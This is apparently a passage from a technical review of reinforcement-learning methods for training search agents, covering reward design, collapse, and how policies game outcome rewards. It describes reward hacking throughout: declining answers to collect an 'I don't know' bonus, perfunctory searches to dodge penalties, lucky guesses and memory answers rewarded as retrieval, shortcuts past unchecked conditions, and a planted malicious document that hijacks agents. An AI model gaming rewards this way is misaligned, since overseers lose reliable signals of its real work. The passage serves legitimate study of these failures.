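In the collapsing Search-R1 runs that Deng and colleagues studied, entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's token choices are, rose sharply before the collapse. Measuring entropy in the F1 runs would help test the drift explanation. Another possible explanation, from a list of diagnoses collected in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026), is an imbalance between positive and negative advantages. If most answers are wrong, most updates make the policy's recent output less likely, including the tag that opens an answer.

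F1-only training doesn't always lead an agent to withhold its answer, either. In *What Broke & Why*, a book of lessons from training runs on a small budget, Verma (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter search agent that collapsed under F1 alone while issuing more and more redundant searches. Two different failures under the same reward also fit drift better than a shared incentive.

### When declining to answer does pay

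Liu and colleagues produced a clear case of reward hacking through non-answers. To train an agent to answer "I don't know" when it can't find the answer, they added a reward of 0.5 for that response whenever no rollout in the group was correct. In a trial with a 3-billion-parameter model, the policy learned to give that response instead of working on hard questions, and its accuracy improved less than under the plain reward.

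If every other rollout in the group declines, declining guarantees a reward of 0.5, while the expected reward for an attempt is roughly its probability of being correct. The policy therefore does better by declining any question it would answer correctly less than half the time. Requiring that no rollout in the group be correct does little to prevent this, because a group in which every rollout declines always meets that condition.

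Liu and colleagues fixed this by restricting when the bonus applies. Early in training, it is available only if the share of "I don't know" responses falls below 5%. Once validation accuracy levels off, the bonus applies more widely, but not to questions on which the rollouts give many different answers, since the policy may still be exploring those. They report that the final agent was more reliable without losing average accuracy.

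### Penalties for not searching and not answering

Xu and colleagues added two penalties to the F1 reward and called the result F1+:

$$R_{F1+} = R_{F1} - 0.1 \cdot \mathbb{I}[\text{no search}] - 0.1 \cdot \mathbb{I}[\text{no answer}]$$

Each indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A rollout that searches without answering gets −0.1, one that neither searches nor answers gets −0.2, and one that searches and answers wrongly gets 0 or a little partial credit. An "I don't know" inside the answer tags would presumably count as an answer and avoid the penalty for not answering.

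With F1+ the answer avoidance disappeared and training was stable. The table gives average test scores over the seven question sets.

| Training reward | 7B, scored by EM | 7B, scored by F1 | 3B, scored by EM | 3B, scored by F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| EM | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1+ | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

F1+ clearly improves on plain F1. Its lead over EM is less certain for the larger model, because the lead is only 0.007 when measured by EM and the EM-trained model did better on PopQA and Bamboogle. The lead is wider for the smaller model and when measured by F1.

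Xu and colleagues also attribute F1's poor results partly to answer length. In the first 250 steps, before any collapse, answers averaged 2.85 in length under F1 and 2.42 under EM, as expected given that F1 penalizes extra words less. But this difference seems too small to matter much, and the F1-trained model scored lower than the EM-trained one even on F1, so the instability is the more likely reason.

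The success of F1+ doesn't show why the policy stopped answering. A penalty for silence would help whether the policy had learned to avoid answering or had drifted, because silence would now score below a wrong answer even on hopeless questions. The researchers introduced both penalties together, so how much each one contributed is unknown.

Wan and colleagues tried something similar in their own agent, which also received zero reward for either a wrong answer or no answer. They added a small reward for ending with an answer, even a wrong one, but it had almost no effect on performance. Their agent may have rarely failed to answer in the first place. *DeepResearcher* penalises a missing answer much more harshly than F1+ does, because its −1 for malformed output also applies to missing tags.

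Some rollouts give no answer only because they reach a length or turn limit, so penalising every missing answer can punish a search that was going well. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) leaves these rollouts out of the policy update, though their rewards still count toward the group's average.

### Reasoning tags before a collapse

The second failure in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* occurred under EM. The usual Search-R1 prompt, which the researchers call the Slow Thinking template, tells the model to reason inside special tags whenever it gets new information. In runs with this prompt, the number of reasoning tags and the response length surged as performance collapsed.

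Three published rollouts show the progression. Early in training, the agent reasoned briefly, searched once and correctly named Luther Gulick as the author of a management acronym. Later, asked when the Jacksonville Jaguars last made the playoffs, it wrote several reasoning blocks, some only a few words long and one empty, but still found the right year. After the collapse, it looked up when the first Curious George book came out, read "1941" in the retrieved passage, and then wrote 1941 in one reasoning block after another without ever answering. The gold answer was 1939, so 1941 would have scored zero even if the agent had submitted it.

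Xu and colleagues call this last stage answer avoidance too, though it looks more like a model stuck in a loop. It also shows that a policy can stop answering under EM, which is further evidence that F1 is not the only cause.

To test whether the policy had learned to stack tags for reward, they correlated the number of reasoning tags in each rollout with its reward. The correlation was 0.431 in the steps before the collapse, compared with −0.047 in stable training. The main text gives the pre-collapse window as 10 steps, but the appendix gives it as 100. With 512 rollouts per step, even 10 steps contain about 5,000 rollouts, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to a small sample.

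A correlation over such a window can show that rollouts with more tags tended to score higher shortly before the collapse, but not that the tags raised the score. EM depends only on the final answer, so an extra tag can't raise it directly. Because the prompt instructs the model to reason after each search, a rollout that searches properly and finishes will contain more tags than one that breaks off early, and that alone could produce a positive correlation. The near-zero correlation in the stable run is also a weak comparison if that run's prompt didn't call for reasoning tags, since there would be few tags to count.

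Still, even if the tags correlate with success only by coincidence, training on an outcome reward alone may reinforce them along with the searches that helped. More tags then appear in later rollouts, including successful ones, which can reinforce them further. This would be misplaced credit rather than reward hacking. To test whether the tags help, one could add empty reasoning blocks to otherwise identical rollouts and measure how often the model still reaches the right answer.

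The fix was to switch to the Fast Thinking prompt template, which drops the instruction to reason and asks the model to search when it needs to and then answer directly. Training became stable, and average EM rose from 0.403 to 0.422 for the larger model and from 0.289 to 0.297 for the smaller one. The larger model did worse on some multi-step questions, falling from 0.386 to 0.360 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and slightly on MuSiQue, but it improved from 0.361 to 0.427 on HotpotQA.

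Xu and colleagues built their final agent, Search-R1++, with this prompt, the F1+ reward and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. It averaged 0.442 with the larger model and 0.331 with the smaller one.

### Does a no-search penalty invite token searches?

F1+ penalises a rollout for not searching because outcome rewards sometimes fail to keep the policy searching, as the next section describes. But the penalty depends only on the number of searches. A policy that can already produce an answer can avoid the 0.1 penalty by issuing any query and ignoring the results. A careful search earns more than this only if it improves the answer.

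Xu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing actions could in theory lead to reward hacking, but they report only benefits. They give search counts for agents trained on EM but not for those trained on F1+, so their results can't rule out perfunctory searches. Search counts might not reveal these, because even under EM, which has no penalty for skipping a search, their smaller model settled on exactly one search per question with all three training algorithms. The queries themselves would be more informative. The most obvious sign would be blank or punctuation-only queries, which *Beyond Outcome Reward* classes as invalid searches.

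The closest documented case involves a model that works with images. In an early experiment for *DeepEyesV2* (2025), researchers gave the model a bonus for writing code because it had stopped writing any. At first it wrote working code, but with more training it produced exactly one code block per question, usually containing only placeholder comments. A penalty for not searching creates much the same incentive as that bonus. Search may be less vulnerable, because even a query that just repeats the question can return something useful.

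*LexiHorizon* gives its search bonus only when the answer is correct, so a policy can't earn the bonus with wrong answers. Verma found this condition necessary after adding several behaviour terms to F1 that applied whether or not the answer was right. The training score reached about 0.50 while exact match on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. But the condition wouldn't stop a policy from doing a perfunctory search and then answering correctly from memory. It also can't be used when penalising a missing answer, because a rollout without an answer is never correct and the penalty would never apply.

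A reward for what a search finds would be harder to obtain with a perfunctory query. SPADER, for example, rewards newly retrieved answers, so a blank query would normally earn nothing.

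## Answering from memory instead of searching

A policy can search properly and still not take its answer from the results. Suppose it answers "Elena Marsh" to the lighthouse question in four rollouts. In the first, it read the name in a retrieved passage. In the second, it searched, found nothing useful and fell back on parametric memory, which is what the model knows from its training. In the third, it remembered the name without searching, and in the fourth, it guessed. Exact match, like any outcome reward, depends only on the final answer, so all four rollouts score 1. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) object in *Search-G1* that such a reward reinforces a redundant search followed by recall as much as an answer based on evidence.

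Training then moves the policy towards whichever succeeds more often, answering from memory or searching. If the policy is right with probability *m* from memory and *s* after searching, rollouts that search earn more on average only when *s* is larger than *m*. On a question the model knows well, both are close to 1, so the reward hardly favours either. If the search engine can't return the evidence, searching doesn't help, and misleading passages can push *s* below *m*.

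Agents almost never answer hard questions correctly from memory. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) looked at 366 questions on which some agents had retrieved the key evidence and others had not. The agents that retrieved it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Memory is much more useful on the standard training sets, whose questions are mostly about Wikipedia articles that the models have probably seen.

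Counting searches doesn't reveal how much a policy relies on memory. In an example from Song and colleagues, an agent trained by supervised fine-tuning was asked when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died. It wrongly recalled that this was George III, searched only for the date of his death, and answered 1820. Their agent trained by reinforcement learning searched for the king first, found William IV, and correctly answered 1837. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a paper on training a medical agent, describes a similar shortcut under outcome-only rewards, in which the model retrieves evidence but then ignores it and guesses.

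### Training questions with missing evidence

The best evidence that agents answer from memory during training comes from Zhao and colleagues, who checked whether the search engine could have supplied the answers. In three common question sets, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, each answer is annotated with the documents that support it. Zhao and colleagues compared these documents with the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that Search-R1 and many other projects use, and found that 295,331 were missing. For 3,321 (37%) of the 9,000 training questions they drew from the three sets, the policy could not retrieve the annotated evidence.

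When Zhao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with the Search-R1 method, sampling eight rollouts per question, the model often answered these questions correctly. If no rollout had found the answer to a question, all eight would have scored zero and the question would have dropped out of the update without doing harm.

| Correct rollouts out of eight | Missing-document questions | Effect on the update |
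|---|---|---|
| None | 1,624 | None |
| Some | 866 | Reinforces the correct rollouts |
| All | 831 | None |

The policy answered 1,697 of the 3,321 questions correctly at least once. The counts imply that between 28% and 48% of all its rollouts on these questions were correct, far above the 2.2% that agents achieved on harder questions without the key evidence.

The policy can learn to guess only from the 866 mixed groups, in which some rollouts were correct and others weren't. Suppose one rollout out of eight names the right person. It gets an advantage of √7, or about +2.6, and each of the other seven gets about −0.4. If the corpus doesn't contain the answer, the correct rollout didn't succeed by searching better. The update still raises the probability of everything it wrote, including its decision to stop searching and commit to a name that no passage supported. The prompt in these runs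 instructed the model to base its answer strictly on retrieved information, but the reward didn't depend on whether it did.

GRPO gives the largest advantages to rare successes, so it reinforces an unlikely guess that happens to be right more strongly than a fact the policy usually recalls.

Zhao and colleagues describe the 866 groups as roughly 10% of the training set. These groups made up a larger share of the training signal, because many of the other questions presumably also had identical scores in every rollout. Even if all 5,679 answerable questions had produced mixed groups, the missing-document questions would have made up 13% of the groups that Search-R1 learned from. The other three training methods in the study produced between 698 and 890 mixed groups from missing-document questions.

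### Could other passages have supplied the answers?

A search can return the answer without returning the annotated document, because the annotations list only the documents that the question's writers used, and another Wikipedia article may state the same fact. Many of the questions also need two or more documents, and the policy may have found one and filled in the rest from memory. Zhao and colleagues say only that the gradient from these groups may largely reflect guesses from memory.

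The questions also differ in how easy they are to guess. According to Cheng and colleagues, 79.9% of HotpotQA's questions are "bridge" questions, in which one fact leads to the next. The rest compare two things, often with only two possible answers. If a policy guesses at random between two answers, eight rollouts will produce a mixed group more than 99% of the time. Random guessing could therefore explain some of the 866 mixed groups, but it can't explain many of the 831 questions that the policy always got right. Those results suggest either reliable memory or evidence from another passage.

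Running the same questions with search switched off would help to separate these explanations, as would checking whether the gold answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved text. Without those checks, 866 is best read as an upper limit on how many groups among the missing-document questions rewarded pure guessing.

### Completing the corpus or removing the questions

Zhao and colleagues tried two repairs. In one, they added the missing documents to the corpus and retrained on all 9,000 questions. In the other, they removed the questions whose documents were missing and retrained on the rest. They applied both repairs to Search-R1 and to three methods that also assign credit to individual steps. GiGPO compares actions that different rollouts took from similar states, Tree-GRPO branches several rollouts from a shared beginning and compares the branches, and IGPO rewards each search by how much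 it raises the policy's probability of producing the gold answer.

The table gives average exact match (EM) over five test sets, and all tests used the completed corpus. The middle column has two figures because Zhao and colleagues trained on the answerable questions once with each corpus.

| Method | Original corpus, all questions | Answerable questions only | Completed corpus, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
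| Search-R1 | 43.7 | 45.8 and 46.1 | 49.5 |
| GiGPO | 44.1 | 45.8 and 46.0 | 47.2 |
| IGPO | 43.7 | 46.8 and 47.9 | 49.1 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6 | 44.0 and 44.9 | 44.6 |

Completing the corpus raised the scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between most of the methods. When every training question was answerable, the choice of training corpus changed the scores by only 0.2 to 1.0 points. For three of the four methods, the study's summary and appendix differ on which corpus gave higher scores, but the gap is small either way.

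The middle column is the most informative for reward hacking. Removing 37% of the training questions improved all four methods, so training on those questions did harm as well as wasting computation. For Search-R1, removing them recovered a little over 2 of the 5.8 points. The rest of the gain from the completed corpus probably comes from the 3,321 additional questions that the policy could learn from. The 2 to 6 point figure therefore overstates the damage from rewarded guessing. Some of these differences may also be noise, since doubling the batch size alone lowered Search-R1's score by nearly 2 points.

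The gain is smaller when the agents search the original corpus at test time. Training on the completed corpus then added 3.7 points for Search-R1, 4.1 for IGPO, 0.9 for GiGPO and nothing for Tree-GRPO. Still, the gains for Search-R1 and IGPO suggest that these two policies learned something about searching that carried over to a less complete corpus.

Training on the incomplete corpus reduced the number of searches for three methods, most clearly for IGPO, which averaged 1.7 searches per question instead of 3.0. But Search-R1 searched more, 2.2 times instead of 1.7, perhaps because it learned to keep looking for absent documents before answering from memory. Rewarding a correct guess also reinforces the searches in the same rollout, so a policy can learn to guess without learning to search less.

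Completing the corpus doesn't affect questions the model can already answer. *DeepResearcher* removed those from its training data. Its developers sampled ten answers to each question from the untrained model, without search, and dropped the question if any of the ten contained the gold answer. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, lists this among the "contamination and novelty gates" that several projects use. A question that the model guesses correctly only one time in ten has a 65% chance of being dropped, so the filter also removes many questions whose answers the model doesn't reliably know. The remaining questions can't teach the policy to recognize when its memory is good enough.

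The difficulty of the training questions also affects how much a policy searches. When Song and colleagues replaced their hardest training questions with moderately hard ones, the policy learned to search less, and its average score fell from 60.8 to 58.8.

### Teaching the policy to search first

Filtering the questions helps only if the policy tries searching. Song and colleagues found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters never searched when they left out the first stage of training, which rewards searching and correct format whatever the answer. They report this in one sentence without figures, but the result is extreme enough to be informative. A policy that never searches produces no successful searches to reinforce, so a reward based only on the answer can't teach it to search.

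The format rule may have made this worse. In the second stage, a format error subtracts 2 points, and searching gives the policy more opportunities to make one. If searching raises expected token F1 by 0.35, the penalty cancels that gain once about 17% of searching rollouts contain a format error that a direct answer would have avoided. In the first stage, a format error forfeits only 0.5, so the policy is penalized less for mistakes while it learns the syntax. That stage is short, with 350 questions compared with 8,148 in the second.

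Song and colleagues also found policies that issued no query, wrote their own text between the markers that normally enclose retrieved documents, and then answered from it. This is still answering from memory, but a program that only looks for the markers would count it as retrieval. The researchers changed the format rules to count documents without a query as an error.

A reward for searching at least once teaches the policy to call the search engine, but not to search well. *Beyond Outcome Reward* trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on EM alone and checked their rollouts for three faults: not searching, repeating a query, and issuing an invalid search. For the smaller model, 23.36% of rollouts had at least one of these faults. The retrieved text contained the gold answer in 43.2% of the faulty rollouts and 64.5% of the others.

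The paper reports accuracies of 19.8% for faulty rollouts and 52.0% for the rest. Together these figures imply an overall accuracy of about 44.5%, but the paper gives 36.0%. The real gap between faulty and other rollouts is probably smaller than 32 points. Some of it may also be due to question difficulty, since a policy is more likely to repeat a query when a question is hard. Only a third of the smaller model's failures to find the answer, and a fifth of the larger model's, had any of these faults.

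The proposed fix trains searching first and answering second. In the first stage, the reward is 1 if the gold answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text and 0 otherwise, whatever the final answer is, so a rollout that doesn't search gets 0. The second stage returns to the exact-match (EM) reward. The table shows the results for the smaller model.

| | EM only | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
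| Rollouts with a search fault | 23.4% | 14.6% | 7.0% |
| Retrieved text contains the gold answer | 59.5% | 62.6% | 64.5% |
| Exact match | 36.0% | 29.2% | 40.3% |

The policy didn't go back to answering from memory when the second stage removed the search reward. The fault rate halved again, presumably because a policy that already searches well gets more reward from searching.

The smaller model's average EM over seven equally weighted question sets rose from 0.336 to 0.363, and the larger model's rose from 0.396 to 0.418. Much of the smaller model's gain comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. Without Bamboogle, the gain falls from 0.027 to 0.013.

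The first stage is also open to reward hacking. After about 50 steps, accuracy dropped abruptly while the share of rollouts that retrieved the gold answer kept rising, so the policy was increasing its reward in a way that made its answers worse. When the second stage started after this drop, training recovered more slowly and was less stable, so the authors switch at the last checkpoint before it. A policy could also exploit the search reward by using its memory. If it already has Elena Marsh as a likely answer, a search for her name will probably return a passage containing it, whether or not that passage mentions a lighthouse.

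Combining the two rewards in a single stage gave a lower average, 0.350. Subtracting 0.2 for faulty searches during the first stage cut the faults to 5.1% by the end of that stage, but it did not make the searches more useful, and the final average was only 0.347.

The policy may also find the evidence and not use it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested this two-stage agent, Search-R1 and ReSearch, and found that good exact-match scores did not guarantee reasoning faithful to the retrieved information.

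### Small bonuses and penalties

Another option is to keep one stage and add a small bonus for searching, similar to the earlier penalties for not searching. *SIGHT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds 0.1 to the answer's F1 score if the rollout contains a search and the F1 is above zero, so even a partial match such as "Elena Ward" can receive the bonus. A rollout whose answer scores zero can still receive 0.2 if the evidence that the policy extracted from its search results contains the gold answer. The paper's ablations remove other parts of the system but not the search bonus, so its effect is unknown.

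GRPO can magnify a search bonus as small as 0.1. If all five rollouts answer correctly and four of them searched, those four earn 1.1 and the direct answer earns 1.0, which gives the direct answer an advantage of −2. Without the bonus, this group would have had no effect. On questions the policy already knows, only the bonus distinguishes the rollouts, so the update reinforces unnecessary searches at full strength.

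Rewards for individual steps can also encourage too much searching. Zhao and colleagues measured how often a search returned documents that the agent had already retrieved, and compared each trained agent with the untrained model given the same search history. The overlap was 40.2% under IGPO, compared with 36.0% for the untrained model, and 26.5% under Tree-GRPO, compared with 8.7%. Search-R1, which has no step-level reward, reduced the overlap from 7.9% to 4.2%. Zhao and colleagues point out that when an IGPO agent's final answer is wrong, the reward for information gained dominates the update and encourages more searching. IGPO still had the highest accuracy on the 2,000 questions used in this comparison, so the extra searches weren't useless.

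### The case for using memory

In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that agents trained on outcome rewards often search too much. The published 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model searched on every question they tested, although it could answer 27.6% of them correctly from memory. Unnecessary searches cost money and can leak private information or expose the agent to malicious pages.

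This seems to contradict *Beyond Outcome Reward*, which found policies that skipped searches under the same EM reward. Both results are possible because, on questions the policy can answer with or without searching, it earns nearly the same reward either way. The starting model, the prompt and the training questions may determine which behavior the policy learns.

Penalising every search to prevent unnecessary ones also discourages useful ones. Lin and colleagues tested a reward of 1 minus 0.05 per search for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example with five correct rollouts, if four search once and the fifth doesn't search, the fifth now gets an advantage of +2, whether the policy knew the answer or guessed it. A lucky guess therefore gets more reward than a correct answer found by searching. On unanswerable questions, the agent trained with this penalty searched only 43.3%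 of the time, compared with 98.5% for Search-R1.

AdaSearch trains the decision whether to search separately from answering. In the first stage, the policy is trained on each question under two prompts, one that allows searching and one that requires an answer from memory. Each prompt has its own GRPO group, so rollouts are compared only with others under the same prompt. The researchers then sample several memory-only answers to each training question and calculate the solve rate, the share that contain the gold answer. In the second stage, the policy is trained to judge whether it can answer from memory. It receives a reward of 1 for answering yes when the solve rate is at least 0.5, or no when the rate is lower. In use, the agent makes this decision first and then answers under the matching prompt.

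| Training method | EM, Qwen 3B | Direct answers that were correct, Qwen 3B | EM, Llama 3B | Direct answers that were correct, Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1 | Almost no direct answers | 40.7 | Almost no direct answers |
| Penalty per search | 33.2 | 36.1% | 36.2 | 41.4% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0 | 45.1% | 39.0 | 53.0% |

AdaSearch searched 34% to 38% less than Search-R1 and lost about 2 points of accuracy. It also searched on every unanswerable question. When the researchers planted a malicious document in the first search result, the attack succeeded 76.7% of the time against AdaSearch and 91.7% against Search-R1, mainly because AdaSearch searched less often.

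AdaSearch makes a good case that memory is sometimes enough, but a weaker case that a 3-billion-parameter model can identify when it is. When the Qwen agent answered from memory instead of searching, it was wrong more than half the time. Searching might not have corrected all of those answers, but always searching was still the most accurate policy on these benchmarks.

### Justified recall and lucky guesses

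Repeated attempts without search can show whether the policy reliably recalls an answer, which a single correct answer can't. If the policy correctly names Elena Marsh in nine attempts out of ten, its recall is reliable, whereas one correct attempt out of ten looks like a guess. The solve rate in AdaSearch measures this reliability, and a high rate justifies answering without searching.

The threshold of 0.5 is lenient for questions with two possible answers. A policy that guesses at random ten times will be right at least five times in 62% of cases, and the question will then count as one it knows. Lin and colleagues found that raising the threshold increased both searching and accuracy, but also led to more unnecessary searches.

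Repeated attempts show whether a search was needed, but not whether a rollout that did search used what it found. Cheng and colleagues test this by deleting the retrieved passages from the transcript just before the answer and letting the model answer again. If the answer changes, it depended on the passages. Running both tests on every rollout would be expensive, so they train two small predictors on the model's internal activations, and refit them as the policy changes. One predicts *b*, the chance that the model can answer without search, and the other predicts *d*, the chance that deleting the evidence would change the answer. The rewards for correct answers are

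$$R_{\text{searched}} = 1 + \lambda\, d\,(1-b) - \eta\, c \qquad R_{\text{direct}} = 1 + \alpha\, b$$

where *c* is 1 if the rollout searched more than once and 0 otherwise, and λ, η and α are fixed weights. If λ and α are equal, a single search whose result fully determines the answer earns more than a direct answer whenever *b* is below 0.5, which is the same dividing line that AdaSearch uses. A lucky direct guess on an unfamiliar question still earns slightly more than 1, but a well-supported answer to the same question earns considerably more.

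That helps only if at least one other rollout finds the evidence. On Zhao and colleagues' missing-document questions, if only one rollout guessed the right answer, it would still rank highest in its group and get a large positive advantage, because every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. Whatever the reward, such questions need a better corpus or a filter that removes them.

The deletion test can also miss evidence that the policy did use. It removes the passages but keeps the policy's reasoning, so if the policy has already written there that a harbour record names Elena Marsh, the answer may stay the same without the record. If the answer does change, it depended on some of the retrieved evidence, but the policy may have relied on one passage and left the question's other conditions unchecked.

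## Reaching the answer from part of the evidence

Many newer training questions describe their answer through a long chain of conditions. A program builds these questions by moving from fact to fact through a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts), then replacing most of the names with vague descriptions. To follow the whole chain, an agent has to identify every unnamed person and place along it. But an outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so an agent that finds it from two or three conditions gets the same reward as one that checked them all.

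In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) documented this shortcut and designed a reward to discourage it. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on DeepDive, a public set of such questions. Each model went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 832 example rollouts, then GRPO training on 2,234 questions. The agents can search the live web, open a page and look for a keyword on it. Their final response contains the answer and an explanation that cites web addresses.

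### One shortcut that worked and one that failed

One DeepDive question asks who took over a scenic road beside an international river in the early 1970s. The answer is the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. The clues to the road start with an entity that raises money for three health organisations, including a hospital whose name suggests a "God's guesthouse". The hospital is on the site of a former religious college in a stone-built city that was once a capital. The clues then lead from the city's buses to a bus depot, a highway and finally the road.

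The 30-billion-parameter agent trained on the outcome reward answered correctly after 21 rounds, using only the end of the question. It named Highway 401, the Thousand Islands Parkway and the commission, and cited Wikipedia for them. Its last reasoning step considered whether the city was Ottawa or St. Paul, but it answered anyway. The response doesn't name the city (Kingston, Ontario), the hospital or the fundraiser.

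It isn't obvious that the agent did anything wrong here. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, call a set of conditions identifying if only one candidate satisfies all of them. If *I* is the collection of identifying sets and *Q(P)* is the smallest number of retrieval calls that can verify the set *P*, then an agent relying only on retrieved evidence needs at least

$$\min_{P \in I} Q(P)$$

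calls. The minimum includes small sets, so a question with fifteen conditions can be as easy as its two most revealing ones. Few scenic roads beside an international river can have changed hands in the early 1970s, so the end of the parkway question probably identifies the answer. A person in a hurry might well stop there too.

The habit does harm when many candidates meet the conditions that the agent checks. Zhang and colleagues give an example from BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. The question describes a spy through her husband's two exposures, another spy he handled and their child's trial, then asks for the nationality of a journalist she helped with a novel. After 37 rounds, the same agent answered "American" and named David Ignatius, a journalist who writes spy novels. The correct journalist was Godfrey Blunden, an Australian.

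They classify this as a shortcut, though the agent's last reasoning reads more like giving up. It considered several possible spies, found none that fitted, and decided to answer "American".

### What changed under the outcome reward

Tool calls per rollout fell early in training, as the agents learned to finish before reaching the length limit. Under the outcome reward, the number of calls recovered slightly and then fell further. Fewer calls could mean better searching, so Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of each question the agents' responses covered. They split BrowseComp questions into single-fact criteria, averaging 10.1 per question, and compared three versions of the 30-billion-parameter agent on questions that all three solved. The last column is for the agent trained with their new reward.

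| Average per question | After SFT | Outcome reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Criteria whose entities the response names | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Those that the cited pages also support | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Those that also link to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

After training on the outcome reward, the agent had less evidence for its correct answers than before. The differences are small, and the counts depend on what the agent writes in its final response, so some of the drop may come from terser writing rather than less checking. The new reward's column is weaker evidence because that reward directly rewards higher counts. Even the agent trained on the new reward connected only about half of the criteria to its answer.

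The test scores suggest that a policy that has learned to stop early can't make much use of extra room. Both agents trained with up to 64,000 tokens per rollout, and at that length the outcome reward improved their scores on all four benchmarks. With 128,000 tokens, they scored below their own SFT versions in four of eight comparisons. The smaller agent scored 41.1 on GAIA, a test of general assistants, compared with 46.0 for its SFT version. The larger one scored 18.9 on BrowseComp, compared with 20.5.

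### Checking the chain

The new reward gives credit for the conditions that an agent can show it has checked. Before training, a language model splits each question into single-fact criteria and replaces each unnamed entity with a placeholder. The model is instructed not to guess what the placeholders stand for. For example, the parkway question could be split into ten criteria, including these four: the city was once a country's capital (fifth), the bus depot gives access to the highway (eighth), a scenic section of the highway became the separate road (ninth), and the entity asked for took over that road in the early 1970s (tenth).

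After each rollout, a judge model records the name that the final response gives for each placeholder, or "null" if there is none. A criterion remains eligible only if the response names every entity in it. The shortcut response names the highway, the river, the road and the commission, so the ninth and tenth criteria remain eligible. The eighth is excluded because the response doesn't name the depot.

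Next, a program extracts the web addresses that the response cites and collects any text the agent saw from those pages. The judge decides whether that text fully supports each remaining criterion. The program takes at most 20 addresses, because an agent could otherwise raise its score by citing a huge number of pages. The cap looks like a precaution, since the agents in the table cited about four. The judge reads all the cited text together, so a citation attached to the wrong sentence does not lower the score as long as some other cited page supports the criterion.

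Finally, the program starts from the agent's answer and works outwards. It keeps a supported criterion if the criterion mentions the answer, or if it shares an entity with a criterion already kept. The criteria reward is

$$R_{\text{criteria}} = \frac{\text{criteria that are named, supported and linked}}{\text{all criteria}}$$

The shortcut response earns 2/10, or 0.2.

The link check matters because a response can meet a criterion with a different name from the one used to generate the question. Suppose a response gives the city as Philadelphia and cites a page confirming that it was once the capital of the United States. The fifth criterion is now named and supported, although Philadelphia has nothing to do with the parkway. The program discards the criterion because no chain of supported criteria connects Philadelphia to the commission.

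When Zhang and colleagues removed the link check and retrained the smaller agent, it learned to find entities that satisfied individual criteria but were unrelated to its answer. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but the agent's average score over the four benchmarks fell from 36.6 to 31.9.

Rollouts from other agents also suggest that links matter. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed which searches contributed to the answer in 1,350 rollouts by five agents. It then tested how well two measures separated correct BrowseComp rollouts from incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The share of conditions the agent had searched for anywhere scored 0.459, while the share it had addressed along the main chain of evidence leading to the answer scored 0.764.

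A linked chain can still lead to the wrong answer. Sang and colleagues examined one rollout in which an agent decided without evidence that the clues pointed to the singer Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic. It then gathered more material about them, even though some of it contradicted the question. The rollout scored well on the researchers' structural measures because the agent had pursued the wrong candidate coherently. The judge in *Chaining the Evidence* would ideally reject the contradicted criteria, but any criteria that happened to be true of the wrong candidate could still count.

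The link check can also discard genuine findings. If an agent correctly identifies Kingston and everything before it but never finds the bus depot, the chain breaks in the middle and most of the early criteria receive no credit. In the table, between 1.3 and 1.7 supported criteria per question failed the link check, and some of those were probably genuine findings cut off by a missing link.

Zhang and colleagues checked the judge's decisions by hand on ten rollouts, which contained 128 hidden entities and 164 criteria. The judge was right on 97.7% of the entities and 95.1% of the criteria, with 3 and 8 mistakes respectively. These error rates are low, but the rollouts came from the SFT model, which had not yet trained against this judge. Training against a judge tends to push a policy toward the cases the judge gets wrong, so the error rate could be much higher on that policy's rollouts.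 The researchers also took the criteria as given, so their check doesn't measure how often the original split of a question was faulty.

### Mixing the two rewards

The criteria reward supplements the outcome reward. Zhang and colleagues call the combined method C-GRPO, for citation-aware GRPO. For each rollout it computes

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{outcome}}\,\frac{R_{\text{criteria}}}{\max R_{\text{criteria}}}$$

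where the maximum is over all the rollouts in the group and α is 0.3. The outcome reward multiplies both terms, so a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its evidence.

Suppose two rollouts both name the parks commission. One satisfies all ten criteria and earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 1. The other takes the shortcut, satisfies two, and earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. The outcome reward alone would be 1 for both.

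The effect on the policy depends on the other rollouts in the group of eight. If all eight are correct and four of them took the shortcut, the thorough ones get an advantage of +1 and the shortcuts get −1. Under the outcome reward, the same group would have no effect. If only one thorough rollout and one shortcut are correct, the thorough one gets about +2.0 and the shortcut about +1.4, whereas the outcome reward would give each about +1.7. In this case C-GRPO still reinforces the shortcut, but less strongly than the outcome reward would. It discourages a shortcut with a reward of 0.76 only when the group's average reward is above 0.76, which happens on questions the policy already answers well.

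Dividing by the best score in the group can also give a shortcut the full reward. If the only correct rollout took the shortcut and no other rollout satisfied more criteria, its score of 0.2 is the group's maximum, so it earns a reward of 1. As with lucky guesses, the method can't give a thorough rollout a higher reward until the policy has produced one.

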